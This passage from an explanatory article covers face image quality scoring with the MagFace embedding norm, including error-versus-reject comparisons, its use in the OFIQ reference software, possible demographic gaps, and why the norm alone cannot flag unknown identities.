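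Suppose the system fails on 50 of 1,000 same-person pairs, an error of 5%. Discarding 100 pairs at random removes about five failures and leaves 45 in 900, which is still 5%. If the 100 pairs are instead chosen using a quality score and include 30 of the failures, 20 in 900 remain, or 2.2%. The error-versus-reject curve plots the error against the share of pairs discarded, and it should fall steeply if the score is good.

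Meng and colleagues drew these curves for three test sets, letting through one in 1,000 different-person pairs. They compared the MagFace norm with six other scores:

- Three scores of visual distortion, one of them BRISQUE, mostly did worst, since they ignore pose and covered faces.
- FaceQNet, a network trained to predict quality, usually did better than the distortion scores.
- SER-FIQ was the strongest competitor in most cases. It runs the network 100 times with random units switched off and measures how much the embedding changes.
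- DUL, which predicts the uncertainty of each embedding, did well on profile faces but poorly on faces of varying age.

The MagFace norm had the lowest curves overall, even when ArcFace supplied the embeddings for matching, so it can predict another network's errors as well as its own. It also needs no extra computation. But the comparison comes from the 2021 paper that introduced MagFace, so it doesn't include newer quality scores. LFW, one of the three test sets, is also so easy that there are few errors to remove.

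The norm can also help without discarding any images. If a system has several images of a person, it can add up the raw embeddings instead of first scaling each to length 1, so that an image with norm 36 counts for more than one with norm 23. On IJB-C, at one false match per million, this raised the share of accepted same-person pairs from 89.3% to 90.2%, compared with 85.7% for ArcFace.

### A MagFace score in official software

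MagFace is used in OFIQ, software for passports and border control that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) describes in *Open Source Face Image Quality 1.0 (OFIQ 1.0)*. OFIQ is the reference implementation of ISO/IEC 29794-5:2025, according to *OFIQ*, a set of questions and answers from eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs large shared IT systems. That standard, *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 5* (2025), contains a model for one overall score, the unified quality score, and separate measures of sharpness, lighting, covered faces and other factors.

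The slides *Face Image Quality Assessment* (Busch, 2024) list an iResNet-50 MagFace network for OFIQ's unified score. They also state that OFIQ supplies the target values for conformance tests, so other software may have to reproduce a MagFace-based score. MagFace may not be the most accurate option, because the selection criteria also included low computing requirements and a permissive licence. OFIQ is still changing, and Biometric Update's *Face biometrics image quality assessment tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration* reports a preview of version 2.0.

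Using one fixed network also avoids the problem that raw norms are not comparable between networks. A norm of 35 indicates a good frontal photograph in MagFace, but it would be well within the worst group in the network of Ranjan and colleagues.

Even within one fixed network, feature norms could differ between groups of people. If the network saw few faces from some group in training, it may have learned fewer of the features that distinguish them, and equally sharp photographs could get smaller norms. The simulation by Draganov and colleagues, in which rarer clusters had smaller norms, is consistent with this. Meng and colleagues found slightly lower norms on a test set with a wide range of ages than on LFW, but neither they nor Kim and colleagues compared demographic groups. If such a gap exists, a passport office that rejects portraits below a fixed score would turn away more people from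 the group with smaller norms. Comparing photographs of different groups taken under identical conditions would show how large any gap is.

### Low quality and unknown identity

A system that searches a gallery of enrolled people also has to reject everyone else, a task Günther (2017) calls open-set identification. The norm alone isn't enough to decide whom to reject. If a stranger enrols today, a photograph taken of them yesterday now shows a known person, but its embedding and norm haven't changed.

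The cosine and the norm answer different questions, as four invented photographs with MagFace-like norms show:

| Photograph | Norm | Best cosine with the gallery | Sensible decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, enrolled person | 36 | 0.70 | Identify |
| Sharp, stranger | 36 | 0.10 | Report as unknown |
| Blurred, enrolled person | 20 | 0.25 | Ask for a better photograph |
| Blurred, stranger | 20 | 0.15 | Ask for a better photograph |

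A sharp photograph of a stranger should have a long embedding because it contains the same kinds of detail as the training faces. A rule that classifies faces with short embeddings as strangers would therefore reject a blurred photograph of an enrolled person and miss a sharp photograph of a stranger. Open-set losses, such as those Vareto and colleagues tested, try to make the norm separate enrolled people from strangers, which ordinary training does not encourage.

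The evidence that sharp photographs of strangers have long embeddings is weaker than the argument for it, because some of the people in the test may have been in the training data. The usual training collections derive from MS-Celeb-1M, a set of celebrity photographs, and the IJB-C test set also includes celebrities. Sharp photographs of people in both sets could have long embeddings partly because the model was trained on those people. A better test would compare private individuals with training identities in photographs of equal quality.

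The norm is better suited to inputs that contain no usable face. *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* (Deng, 2023) notes that a recogniser assigns one of its known identities even to a detection with no face, unless a later step applies a confidence threshold. The cosine alone may not catch this, because it rescales even very short embeddings to the same length as the others, so a faint accidental resemblance can count as much as a strong one.
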